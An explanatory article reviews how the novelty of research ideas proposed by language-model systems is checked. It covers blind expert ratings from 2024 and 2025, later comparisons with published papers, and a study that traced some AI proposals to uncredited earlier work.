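# Checking the novelty of AI-proposed research ideas

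## What it takes to show that a research idea is new

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write research proposals that name a problem, describe a method and set out experiments to test it. Since about 2024, research groups have built systems that produce such proposals in large numbers, mostly for research on AI, and some of these systems also run the experiments and write the paper. Before anyone commits months of work to a proposal, someone has to find out whether the idea has already been published. Any procedure for doing this, human or automated, is a novelty check. Patent examiners and journal reviewers have long made such checks, but AI proposals change the conditions under which the checks are made.

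### How an AI system proposes ideas

Most of the systems follow a similar plan. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes an early example in detail. It was built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in mid-2024. The system starts with a topic, such as prompting methods that make language models more factual. The model writes queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and follows the references in the results until it has collected 120 papers. It then scores each paper on relevance, experimental content and potential to inspire new projects.

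The model then writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic. Each prompt contains the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the top of the list, six worked examples, and the titles of all ideas so far, which it is told not to repeat. Because the model still repeats itself, a second program converts every idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and deletes ideas that are too close to one another. About 5% of the ideas remain, or roughly 200 per topic.

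The model expands the surviving ideas into full proposals on a fixed template, which runs from the problem statement to a fallback plan in case the method fails. It then ranks the proposals in a five-round tournament, comparing them in pairs and giving a point to the better one. According to *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), which describes the same system, the model finally searches Semantic Scholar again for papers that resemble the finished proposal. It compares the proposal with each of the ten closest papers and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially similar.

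Only that last step checks novelty. The retrieval at the start happens before any idea exists, so it can only collect papers about the topic, and the closest prior work may be in a different field under a different name. Removing duplicates compares the ideas only with each other, so two hundred distinct ideas could all already be in the literature.

Other systems vary the plan. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) describes some that give the model a map of links between concepts from distant fields, some that have several models criticise each other's suggestions, and some that retrain the model. The novelty check varies at least as much. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 17 systems. One of them, AI Scientist, searches for up to ten rounds and discards any idea that the model labels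 not novel. ResearchAgent has a model score originality from 1 to 5 without a new search, and never rejects an idea because of its score. AI-Researcher has the model pick the most novel of five ideas and drops the other four. In all its forms, the check helps decide which ideas receive computing time and human attention.

### New compared with what, and on what date

A claim that a research idea is new is incomplete unless it specifies a date and a body of prior work. The prior work, L, is everything published before that date that could already contain the idea. The idea is old if at least one paper in L anticipates it, and new if none does.

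Liu and colleagues designed an experiment in which the same idea can be old or new, depending on the papers it is compared with. They took recent machine-learning papers, had a model reword each one as a fresh proposal, and compared the proposal with a reference pool, a fixed list of up to 20 earlier papers. The correct verdict is "old" if the pool includes the source paper and "new" if it doesn't. The verdict can also depend on the date of the check. The same researchers had a model generate ideas from 2025 papers and kept those with a contribution that papers after March 2026 went on to establish, as long as the earlier papers in the pool had established none of it. A check against work published up to March 2026 should pass such an idea, but a check made some months later could justifiably reject it.

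Researchers choose L and the date to suit their purpose, and these choices are easy to overlook. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scores "local" novelty against the eight papers the model received as input, and "global" novelty against further papers from a web search. An idea can get a high local score because the paper that anticipates it was not among the eight. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to consider only papers available until April 2024, which they give as the end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data. That date suits the question of whether the model could have reused something from its training. A researcher deciding whether to spend the coming year on the idea needs today's date, because even a paper published last month could show that the idea is not new.

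Whether earlier work anticipates an idea depends on how novelty is defined, and the definitions in the literature are fairly generous. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collects definitions under which an idea is new if it introduces an unknown element, combines known elements in a way nobody has tried, or carries them into a new context. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a working rule. The paper splits an idea into its purpose, mechanism and evaluation method, and counts it as new if it differs from all retrieved papers in at least one of these, combines them uniquely, or applies them in a new domain. Under this rule, an idea can be new even if every part of it is old. A known method evaluated in a new way would also pass, which many reviewers would dispute. *Is this Idea Novel?* uses a five-point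 scale instead of a yes-or-no judgment, and its middle score covers incremental updates and new combinations of known approaches.

### Three things that novelty is not

An idea can seem new, be important or be correct without being new.

Rated novelty is the score a reader gives for how new an idea seems. Si and colleagues collected such scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, from researchers who did not know whether a person or a model had written the proposal. Such a score depends on what the reader has read and remembers. Two of Shahid and colleagues rated 51 ideas against a set of supplied papers and found that they had sometimes drawn on their wider knowledge of the field instead. For a second round, they used only the supplied papers. This made the judgments comparable, but it excluded the wider knowledge that often helps an expert recall the earlier paper that shows an idea is not new.

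Importance is in principle separate from novelty, but in practice the two get mixed up. Shahhosseini and colleagues treat scientific creativity as novelty plus value, meaning whether an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. Si and colleagues likewise asked their reviewers for separate scores on excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness. The benchmark of Schopf and Färber, however, takes its novelty scores from 2022 and 2023 peer reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The review form asked for one score on "Technical Novelty and Significance" and another on "Empirical Novelty and Significance". A reviewer who found a method new but trivial could not record that distinction in either score, so a low score given for triviality counts as low novelty.

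Whether an idea is correct is a separate question from whether it is new. A flawless proof can repeat a theorem from a century ago. An entirely new proposal can fail in its first experiment, and nobody knows whether it will until someone runs that experiment.

### Why "novel" means "nothing found"

Under this definition, showing that an idea is new would require ruling out every paper in L, which no search does, whereas one paper that anticipates the idea is enough to show that it is old. Shahid and colleagues put the number of potential matches for an idea at hundreds of millions of papers. Any search examines only a small part of these, and some prior work is not in the index at all. Calling an idea "novel" after a check therefore means only that one search, of certain sources up to a certain date, found nothing that anticipates it. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*,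 attaches this caveat to an AI system's solution of an open mathematical problem. A literature search found no earlier solution, but the paper notes that one may still exist because "it is impossible to disprove the possibility".

A search that finds no earlier paper is some evidence that an idea is new. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find such a paper if one existed. An afternoon's search by a specialist who knows the field's older vocabulary provides good evidence, while a single keyword query provides little. Without a description of the search, readers have almost no basis for judging a claim of novelty.

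The verdict "old" can also be wrong, since someone has to judge whether the earlier paper contains the idea. But anyone can check that judgment by comparing the proposal with the paper.

### Two steps and two kinds of error

Checking whether an idea is new involves finding the closest prior work and then judging whether that work anticipates the idea. Gupta and Pruthi divide the task this way. Shahid and colleagues arrived at the same division after trying to rate ideas themselves, when they struggled both to find the relevant literature and to agree on what should count as new.

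Finding the decisive paper and judging the idea against it fail for different reasons and need different remedies. If the search misses that paper, even an excellent judge will pass the idea. To find out which step is at fault, researchers hold one of them fixed. Gupta and Pruthi give a model the proposal together with its source paper, which tests only the judgment, and then repeat the test without the source, so that the model must find it. A reference pool like the one Liu and colleagues use also tests mainly the judgment, because the source is one of some 20 papers rather than one of millions. A good result there is little evidence of how the same check would perform in an open search, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

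A novelty check can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a system proposes ten ideas, three of which are already published, and the check rejects two of the published ideas and one new one. The published idea it accepted is a miss, and the new idea it rejected is a false alarm. The miss rate is one in three, because only the three published ideas can be missed, and the false-alarm rate is one in seven, because seven of the ideas are new.

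| | Check rejects | Check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Already published (3) | 2 | 1 (miss) |
| New (7) | 1 (false alarm) | 6 |

Of the seven ideas that pass the check, one is old, compared with three in ten before the check. An idea that passes is therefore more likely to be new, but the check does not prove that it is.

Liu and colleagues score such a check by subtracting its false-alarm rate from the share of old ideas it catches. The check in the example scores 2/3 minus 1/7, or about 0.52, while a check that passes everything or rejects everything scores zero. Scoring by how often the check is right would be misleading, because the check in the example is right eight times out of ten, but one that passes everything without looking would still be right seven times out of ten.

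A miss tends to be discovered late, when the experiments are finished and a reviewer recognises the method, while a false alarm usually goes undiscovered because nobody pursues the idea. Losing a good idea this way matters less for a system with 200 candidates than for a doctoral student with only one.

### What changes when a machine makes the proposal

Human researchers usually read a good part of the relevant literature before proposing an idea, and they produce ideas slowly enough to limit how many need checking. Language models remove this limit, and Wang and colleagues generated 45,000 ideas for a single study. Checking has not become easier to the same degree. A manual check requires someone who knows the field to review earlier work thoroughly, which Schopf and Färber consider infeasible at scale and Gupta and Pruthi call a critical bottleneck. For every proposal, the reviewer must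 find the closest prior work and decide whether it makes the idea old. If a specialist spent just one hour on each of the 200 or so candidates that survive for one topic, the work would take five working weeks.

The other change is that a proposal may not credit its sources. A human author normally cites the work that an idea builds on, and a sceptical colleague can ask about the rest. The proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined did not acknowledge their sources, and when the two researchers asked models to add citations, the models mostly named a few well-known papers. This makes room for disguised reuse, in which a proposal's core method matches prior work but is described in different words and without a citation. Gupta and Pruthi call this plagiarism, but "disguised reuse" is preferable here because it implies nothing about intent, which is hard to attribute to a language model.

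Recovering the sources of an idea after a model has written it is laborious. Wang and colleagues give a model eight papers and have it write an idea. They then remove one paper at a time, run the model over the same text again, and measure how much its predictions for each next word change. The paper whose removal causes the largest change counts as the leading source for that part of the idea. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so they used open-weight models, and the order of the papers in the prompt strongly affects the scores. More importantly for a novelty check, the method can only rank papers that were in the prompt. It cannot trace what the model learned from millions of documents in training, so whoever checks the proposal has to start from its text alone and look for an earlier paper that may use different vocabulary.

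## How experts rated the novelty of AI ideas before and after they were carried out

In 2024, Si and colleagues asked specialists to score AI and human proposals without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came from their system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Researchers still cite the scores, however, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026.

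### The blind comparison of 2024

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and had each write one proposal. Most were doctoral students, and the group averaged 12 published papers. They chose among seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. All seven concerned prompting, or finding instructions that make a language model perform better. For each human proposal, Si's team added an AI proposal on the same topic. A third group of 49 proposals also came from the AI system, but a member of the team selected them by hand instead of relying on the model's ranking. The two AI groups share 17 proposals.

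The human writers and the model received the same instructions, template and worked example. A language model then edited every proposal into a single style, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the edited AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer after editing, averaging almost 1,200 words compared with about 900 for the human proposals.

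Seventy-nine reviewers, nearly all of whom had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, wrote 298 reviews. Each review included five scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, selected by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
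| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The gap of 0.80 points in novelty is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. However, several reviews concern the same proposal, so counting each review separately overstates the sample size. Si and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using one average score per proposal, which gave 5.62 for AI proposals and 4.86 for human ones. They also compared scores within each reviewer and found that the same person rated AI proposals 0.94 points higher on average. The gap was significant both times. It is still small compared with the spread of scores, which had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points in each group, so many human proposals outscored many AI ones.

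The study did not show that AI ideas are less feasible than human ones. The difference of 0.27 points was not significant in any of the three analyses, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight disadvantage for AI ideas. Later work, such as *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), cites the study as showing that AI ideas are often less feasible than human proposals. This misunderstanding probably comes from the study's abstract, which describes the AI ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility.

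### What the novelty score measured

The review form defined novelty as whether an idea is creative, differs from existing work on the topic and brings fresh insights, so only one of the three criteria compares the idea with prior work. Reviewers also tended to give higher novelty scores to ideas they found more exciting, with a correlation of 0.72, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Novel ideas may be more exciting, but reviewers may also have rated ideas as more novel because they liked them.

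On the novelty scale, a 3 meant that a reviewer could find very similar ideas, and a 5 meant that the idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper. A 6 meant that the differences were probably enough for one. The AI ideas averaged 5.64, just below that level, although their median score was 6. The human ideas were a low baseline for comparison, with an average below 5.

Part of the reason may be that the human writers did not submit their best ideas. They had ten days, and 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, so the system's ideas were being compared with fairly ordinary ones from these researchers.

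Si and colleagues encouraged reviewers to search for related work online and told them to treat everything that had appeared before July 2024 as existing work. They did not require a search, and only reviewers who gave a low score had to name similar papers, so a reviewer could give a high score without showing that they had searched. Each review took about half an hour in total and also covered feasibility, effectiveness and other criteria.

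In the study by Si and colleagues, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not novel, so in at least a quarter of the reviews the reviewer knew of or found relevant prior work. The other 218 are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who searched thoroughly and found nothing looks the same as one who never searched. One reviewer praised an idea as "one that I have not heard of before", which describes what the reviewer remembered. Si and colleagues do not say how many of the 80 reviews concerned AI proposals. If most did, the AI ideas received their higher average rating even though reviewers cited prior work against them more often. If few did, the reviewers may have had more trouble connecting AI ideas with the papers they resembled.

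An AI idea could score higher for novelty than an equally derivative human idea because its origins are harder to see. The model that edited the proposals was instructed not to rename any method, so reviewers saw invented names such as "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", which a search engine cannot match to earlier work. Human proposals tended to build openly on known work, and one reviewer immediately recognised a proposal as an existing technique, program-of-thought prompting, with one extra step. The study did not test whether hidden origins raised the scores of AI ideas, and the guessing test only rules out obvious differences in style.

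### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had other researchers turn 43 of the proposals into finished projects, 24 from AI and 19 from human writers. Participants named the topics they knew, and the organisers assigned them a proposal from those topics at random so that they couldn't pick the most promising ones. Neither the participants nor the later reviewers knew whether an idea came from AI or a human.

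Participants could change details such as the datasets or the models under test, but not the core method. One proposal was so vague that its participant had to invent the method, so the organisers dropped it from the study. Each remaining project took roughly 100 hours and produced a short paper and code. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews using a form similar to the previous year's.

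| Average score | AI, before | AI, after | Change | Human, before | Human, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores fell significantly further for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures, and AI ideas lost their lead in novelty. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the final differences is significant. If all 181 reviews are treated as independent, human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. That analysis overstates the sample size, because it counts reviews of the same project separately. The firm result is therefore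 the larger fall in AI scores, and the study leaves open whether human ideas ended up better.

Poorer execution of the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers also scored how closely each project followed its original proposal, and the averages were almost identical, at 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones. Code quality was also the same. Participants spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas, about 94 hours compared with 113, so the difference in effort may have had a small effect.

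### Why the scores fell

Si and colleagues first examined the changes that participants had made. Both groups averaged about three changes per project, all to experimental details. One notable difference was that six AI proposals had promised evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. An early reviewer had named the planned human study in one of these proposals as a possible major contribution. But even without these six projects, the scores for AI ideas fell significantly further than those for human ideas.

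The study's main explanation is that reviewers of a finished project have more to judge. Before execution, reviewers often gave an idea credit on the assumption that it would work, and several wrote that the project would be worth publishing if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and one method for making a model's replies more empathetic proved hardly better than simply asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs, which reviewers had rarely mentioned when they had only the proposals.

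This explains the fall in excitement and effectiveness well, but only partly explains the fall in novelty. If reviewers had scored novelty only by comparing the idea with prior work, disappointing results should not have changed the score. The reviewers of the completed projects may have found earlier papers that the first reviewers missed, or a weak project may have lowered all their scores. Reviewers may also be able to understand a method better from a working implementation than from a proposal, and so recognise a familiar technique despite its unusual name.

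The analysis does not show which of these happened. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments into ten categories, one of which combines novelty with motivation. They did not count how many reviewers cited prior work that the first round had overlooked, so the drop of 1.05 points is not evidence that the AI ideas had already been published.

The second group of reviewers could also count papers published before December 2024 as prior work, a cutoff five months later than the first group's, and their score descriptions were longer and somewhat stricter. Some AI ideas may have lost novelty because someone published something similar in the meantime. However, the human ideas were judged with the same cutoff and score descriptions by the same reviewers, and their average score barely changed. These changes can explain the extra fall in the AI ideas' scores only if they affected AI ideas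 more, for instance because the newest papers happened to resemble the AI ideas.

Si and colleagues checked whether ideas that scored high on novelty before execution also scored high afterwards. The correlation was −0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones, so the first score barely predicted the second. The human average stayed stable because the rises and falls of individual ideas cancelled out. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, the estimates are rough, and a true correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with them. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which weakens any correlation. Still, whether an earlier paper contains an idea hardly changes in a few months, so a score that measured this well should have been more consistent.

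Untested ideas can also look better in writing than tested ones. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tried. A judge given only the final text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this. The comparison concerns the quality of ideas more than their novelty, but it suggests that a persuasive description can still sway a judge who has access to a search.

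### From "rated more novel" to "is new"

The 2024 scores are evidence that AI ideas are new only if reviewers would have recognised ideas that had already been published. Nobody measured how often they would. Si and colleagues could have done so by mixing in some published ideas, reworded as proposals, and counting how many the reviewers missed.

The system's own novelty check and a separate feasibility filter together removed only about 1% of the finished proposals. That figure alone doesn't show whether almost all the proposals were new and feasible or the filters missed most of the problems. Gupta and Pruthi later traced some of the study's example proposals to earlier papers, so the novelty check did miss some prior work.

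A higher average novelty score for AI ideas also doesn't show whether a particular idea is new, which someone needs to know before spending months on it. Suppose that 30 out of 100 AI ideas are already published and score 3, while the other 70 score 6.8. The average is 5.66, almost exactly what the study found, so a higher average is compatible with a substantial share of old ideas.

The same reviewers judged both groups, so any failure to recognise prior work should have affected both sets of scores. This supports the comparison if prior work was equally easy to recognise in both groups. If it was harder to recognise in the AI proposals, the reviewers will have missed more of it there, and part of the 0.80-point difference will reflect that. Even a perfectly fair comparison would show only that the AI ideas were newer than the human ones, not that they were new.

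The scores support the more limited conclusion that specialists in mid-2024 found these proposals less familiar than ideas their colleagues had written within ten days. This is some evidence of novelty, but it would be stronger if each reviewer had recorded what they searched for.

### Newer models against published papers

These studies are expensive, which may be why nobody seems to have repeated them. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) notes that research on the novelty of generated ideas is small and specific because it depends on human annotation. The closest recent studies compare AI ideas with published papers instead of with ideas people write for the study.

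In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were not good ideas the field had overlooked.

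Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the AI proposals overlap with human papers. A language model compared each human paper with the most similar proposals on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The AI proposals reached only 18% of the overlap that human papers have with one another. Low overlap can mean that an idea is new, outdated or unattractive, because the proposals were compared with later papers. A proposal that repeats a paper from 2019 may also resemble nothing from 2026.

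In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested research questions instead of full proposals. They reconstructed the questions behind 746 frequently cited computer-science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background literature. Domain experts preferred the papers' questions and found that many of the models' questions were narrow or stayed too close to a single source.

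The 2024 and 2026 studies compared AI ideas with different kinds of human work, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In 2024 the human ideas were ones that most writers had just thought of. In 2026 the human work had already survived months of experiments, often peer review, and, in the case of Sinhahajari and colleagues, selection by citations. Weak ideas would rarely have got that far. The human standard was therefore easy in 2024 and hard in 2026, and neither kind of study shows whether models have become better or worse at finding new ideas since 2024.

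### How alike the ideas are

Even if each AI idea is new compared with the literature, the ideas may be similar to each other. Si and colleagues removed duplicates and kept about 200 ideas per topic. They found that the share of new ideas fell with every batch, until almost all the ideas generated were repeats.

The figure of 200 depends on the threshold for calling two ideas duplicates. The researchers counted two ideas as duplicates if the similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.8, a threshold they chose after looking at examples. In one pair from the paper, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", both ideas have a model consider several possible answers at once and derive its uncertainty from them. Their similarity is 0.77, so they count as different ideas. A reader who treated such pairs as duplicates would probably count fewer than 200.

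Newer models still repeat themselves, but how much depends on the setup. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each proposal's content did not appear in the other proposals most similar to it. Human papers scored between 84% and 88%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from July 2026, scored between 13% and 19% when it chose its own direction within a field. It scored between 52% and 63% when the researchers assigned it topics and let it consult earlier proposals. In the same setup, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, scored between 65% and 81%, which is close to the human level in one field. Much of the variety therefore has to come from whoever assigns the topics.

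Chen and colleagues studied what kinds of ideas models tend to propose. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked them to propose an idea. Another model sorted all the ideas, human and AI, by why the research was needed and how it would make its contribution. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

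Among the human ideas, 12.1% started from the observation that separate lines of research should be connected, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of AI ideas, depending on the model. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas. Human researchers more often replaced one component of a known method or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. Extra reasoning did not help in either of the two models tested with it, and in Qwen3-8B it raised the share of ideas about connecting research from 50% to 71%.

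Part of this pattern could come from the task. A model that is given a handful of papers and told to look for gaps across them will naturally connect them, whereas the researchers who wrote the real papers could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of experience. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts and with full-text summaries instead of abstracts. They caution that interactive systems or ones that search more extensively might behave differently.

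An untried combination of existing elements counts as new under the usual definitions, and one of the 2024 reviewers praised an AI idea for this reason. A model that mostly combines existing elements can therefore earn good novelty scores without introducing a new one. Nobody has sorted the 2024 proposals by whether they introduce a new element, so it is unknown whether this contributed to the 0.80-point lead.

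Different models also tend to propose the same combinations. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different companies, worked from the same earlier papers, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 between the human idea and the models' ideas. Research groups that give the same literature to different models are therefore likely to get related proposals. A search of published work will not reveal the overlap until one of the groups publishes.

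## Prior work found in AI proposals when experts searched for it

The reviewers in the 2024 study could give a proposal a high novelty score without looking for earlier work. In a study released in February 2025, Gupta and Pruthi instead told experts to assume that each AI-written document had taken its method from an earlier source, and to find that source.

### How the experts searched

The study covered 50 documents from two systems. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 proposals with the system of Si and colleagues, and four more were examples from the Si team's paper. The other ten were papers by AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that also runs experiments and writes up the results.

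The fresh proposals covered 12 topics in language research, such as machine translation, speech processing and reducing false statements by models. The 13 experts, including Gupta, came from five universities and two industrial laboratories. Twelve of them each received five proposals and examined the three closest to their own field. Two of the 13 handled the 14 published examples. The experts often spent more than an hour on a single document, whereas a whole review in the 2024 study took about half an hour.

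The experts looked for earlier papers with the same method and scored what they found on a five-point scale.

| Score | Relation between the document's method and earlier papers |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every part of the method corresponds to a part of the method in one or two earlier papers |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mixture of methods from two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | The method clearly resembles existing work, but no small group of papers accounts for it |
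| 2 | The method resembles existing work slightly and is mostly new |
| 1 | The method is completely new |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. A score of 5 roughly matches what counts as an old idea in a novelty check. A score of 4 is harder to classify, because an untried combination of known elements usually counts as new. A proposal that mixes three papers without crediting them may still be the first to combine them.

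Whenever an expert reported a strong match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors whether they agreed and adjusted the score based on their answer.

### How many documents had a source

The experts reported strong matches for 18 of the 50 documents (36%). Twelve documents (24%) still scored 4 or 5 after the source authors confirmed the match. Only two documents scored 1.

The source authors' corrections suggest that the gap between 36% and 24% reflects disagreement with the experts' scores rather than just missing replies. Gupta and Pruthi report that source authors lowered the score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two points or more in 22.2%. These percentages fit a total of 18 cases, with six one-point cuts and four larger ones. A cut of two points or more always takes a document's score below 4. If the total is 18, source authors considered at least four of the six lost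 matches much weaker than the expert had, which makes 24% the better figure.

Five of the 14 published examples (36%) had confirmed matches, compared with seven of the 36 fresh proposals (19%). With so few documents, chance could explain the difference, but so could the way the study began. Gupta had examined ten of the published examples in an early exploration and had given six of them a 4 or a 5. The study then included these examples in its total. Including the cases that first raised suspicion tends to push a rate up, so the fresh proposals give a less biased estimate of how often the system of Si and colleagues reuses a published method. Even that estimate is rough, because seven matches in 36 proposals are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 35%.

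### A renamed method for measuring uncertainty

One example from Si's team, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how far a user can trust a language model's answer. Gupta and Pruthi traced its method to a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues on the same problem.

Lin's method has the model answer the same question several times and scores each pair of answers by how similar they are in meaning. The scores go into a weighted adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column for each answer. The method then derives the model's uncertainty from the pattern in the table. That uncertainty is probably low if all the answers agree and high if they fall into several groups.

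Suppose that a model answers a question four times. Answers A, B and C mean the same, and D contradicts them. With 1 for the same meaning and 0 for a different one, the matrix looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A simple measure of uncertainty is one minus the average entry. Ten of the 16 entries are 1, so the uncertainty is 1 − 10/16, or about 0.38. It would be 0 if all four answers agreed and 0.75 if all four differed. Real similarity scores can also fall between 0 and 1, but the calculation is the same.

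The AI proposal also compares several answers and derives the uncertainty from how they relate. It uses a "resonance graph" where Lin's paper uses a weighted adjacency matrix. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and a weighted adjacency matrix is the standard way to record how strong each link is. Here, each answer is a point and each similarity score is the strength of a link. The two terms therefore describe the same object, and "resonance" adds nothing to the method.

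The new name hides Lin's paper from a keyword search, but a search that describes the steps in plain words is more likely to find it. The specialists who rated the proposal in 2024 did not connect it to Lin's paper. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that even experts overlook this kind of reuse unless they look for it. In Gupta and Pruthi's tests, automated detectors also did poorly when they had to find the source themselves.

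### Copying, rediscovery and recombination

When a proposal matches an earlier paper, the model may have copied the method from that paper, having seen it in its training data or prompt. It may also have rediscovered the method without drawing on the paper, or recombined standard techniques in an obvious way that someone else had already used. Any of these could explain the uncertainty proposal. Researchers already knew how to sample several answers and group them by meaning, so a person who had never read Lin's paper might also have thought of putting the similarities into a graph.

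The experts compared finished texts, which could match whether or not the model had copied. They considered only papers from before the model's training cutoff, so the model could have seen any of the sources. Copying is therefore possible in every case, but the overlap alone doesn't prove it. Gupta and Pruthi point out that the system's instructions prohibited copying or building on the papers the model retrieved. This doesn't rule out copying, because the model may not have followed the instructions, and it may have known the method from its training data.

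Matches with papers that appeared after the model's training data ended would be more informative, because the model cannot have copied them if the system also had no way to retrieve them. Counting these matches would show how often a model reaches a published method on its own. If they were nearly as common as matches with older papers, there would be little reason to suspect that the model copied the older ones, but if they were rare, copying would be the more likely explanation. Sharing an arbitrary setting or a mistake with a paper would also be evidence of copying, since two independent researchers would be unlikely to have it in common.

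Whether an AI copied a method or rediscovered it affects how people judge the missing citation, but not whether the idea is new. One of the study's peer reviewers argued that a human author may forget or reinvent earlier work but may not steal it. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism expert in Berlin, says intent doesn't matter, because taking ideas without citing them is plagiarism even when a machine with no intent does it, the Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii se ceartă pe definiția plagiatului*. Scientists at Northwestern University and the US National Institutes of Health want the definition of research misconduct to hold the user responsible. They warn that users who do no background research may not notice that a tool has taken someone's idea, according to EIN Presswire's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing*.

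### Did the instructions inflate the count?

Before the study appeared at ACL, a major conference on language technology, two of its four anonymous reviewers feared that experts who presume copying will see it everywhere. Gupta and Pruthi replied that, in programming, people who assume a program contains bugs find more of them, and others can then confirm that the bugs are real. In the study, confirmation came from the source authors.

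The source authors lowered more than half of the scores, so the experts had indeed overstated the overlap. These reductions also contradict another reviewer's suspicion that the source authors were simply eager to claim credit for someone else's proposal. The 12 matches that remained after this step are more credible as a result. However, the source authors saw only the cases in which an expert had already reported a match, and they could probably guess what the question was about.

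One reviewer proposed adding some documents known to be original, which would have allowed an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Gupta and Pruthi offered to print the two documents that had scored 1. Those two documents cannot show how often the experts raise false alarms, because the experts themselves had judged them to be new.

A separate problem is that 40 of the 50 documents came from one system, and the experts picked which three of their five proposals to examine. Experts who pick a familiar subject are more likely to know the source, which makes the search more thorough. But they may also pick a proposal because it already looks like something they have read, which would raise the rate. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this possible bias. They justify the choice of system by noting that it uses common prompting methods and that its ideas had gone through the most extensive human evaluation.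 Those are good reasons to study it, but they do not make 24% an estimate for AI proposals in general.

### What the experts may have missed

Some errors would make the true figure higher. Only one expert examined each fresh proposal, and a second might have recognised a source that the first had never read. Source authors also never saw proposals that scored 3 or less, so the confirmation step could remove false positives but could not recover missed cases.

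For these reasons, Gupta and Pruthi call 24% a lower bound. This is reasonable for the 50 documents, as long as the confirmed matches are correct, but the rate could well be lower for other systems or for a new sample from the same system.

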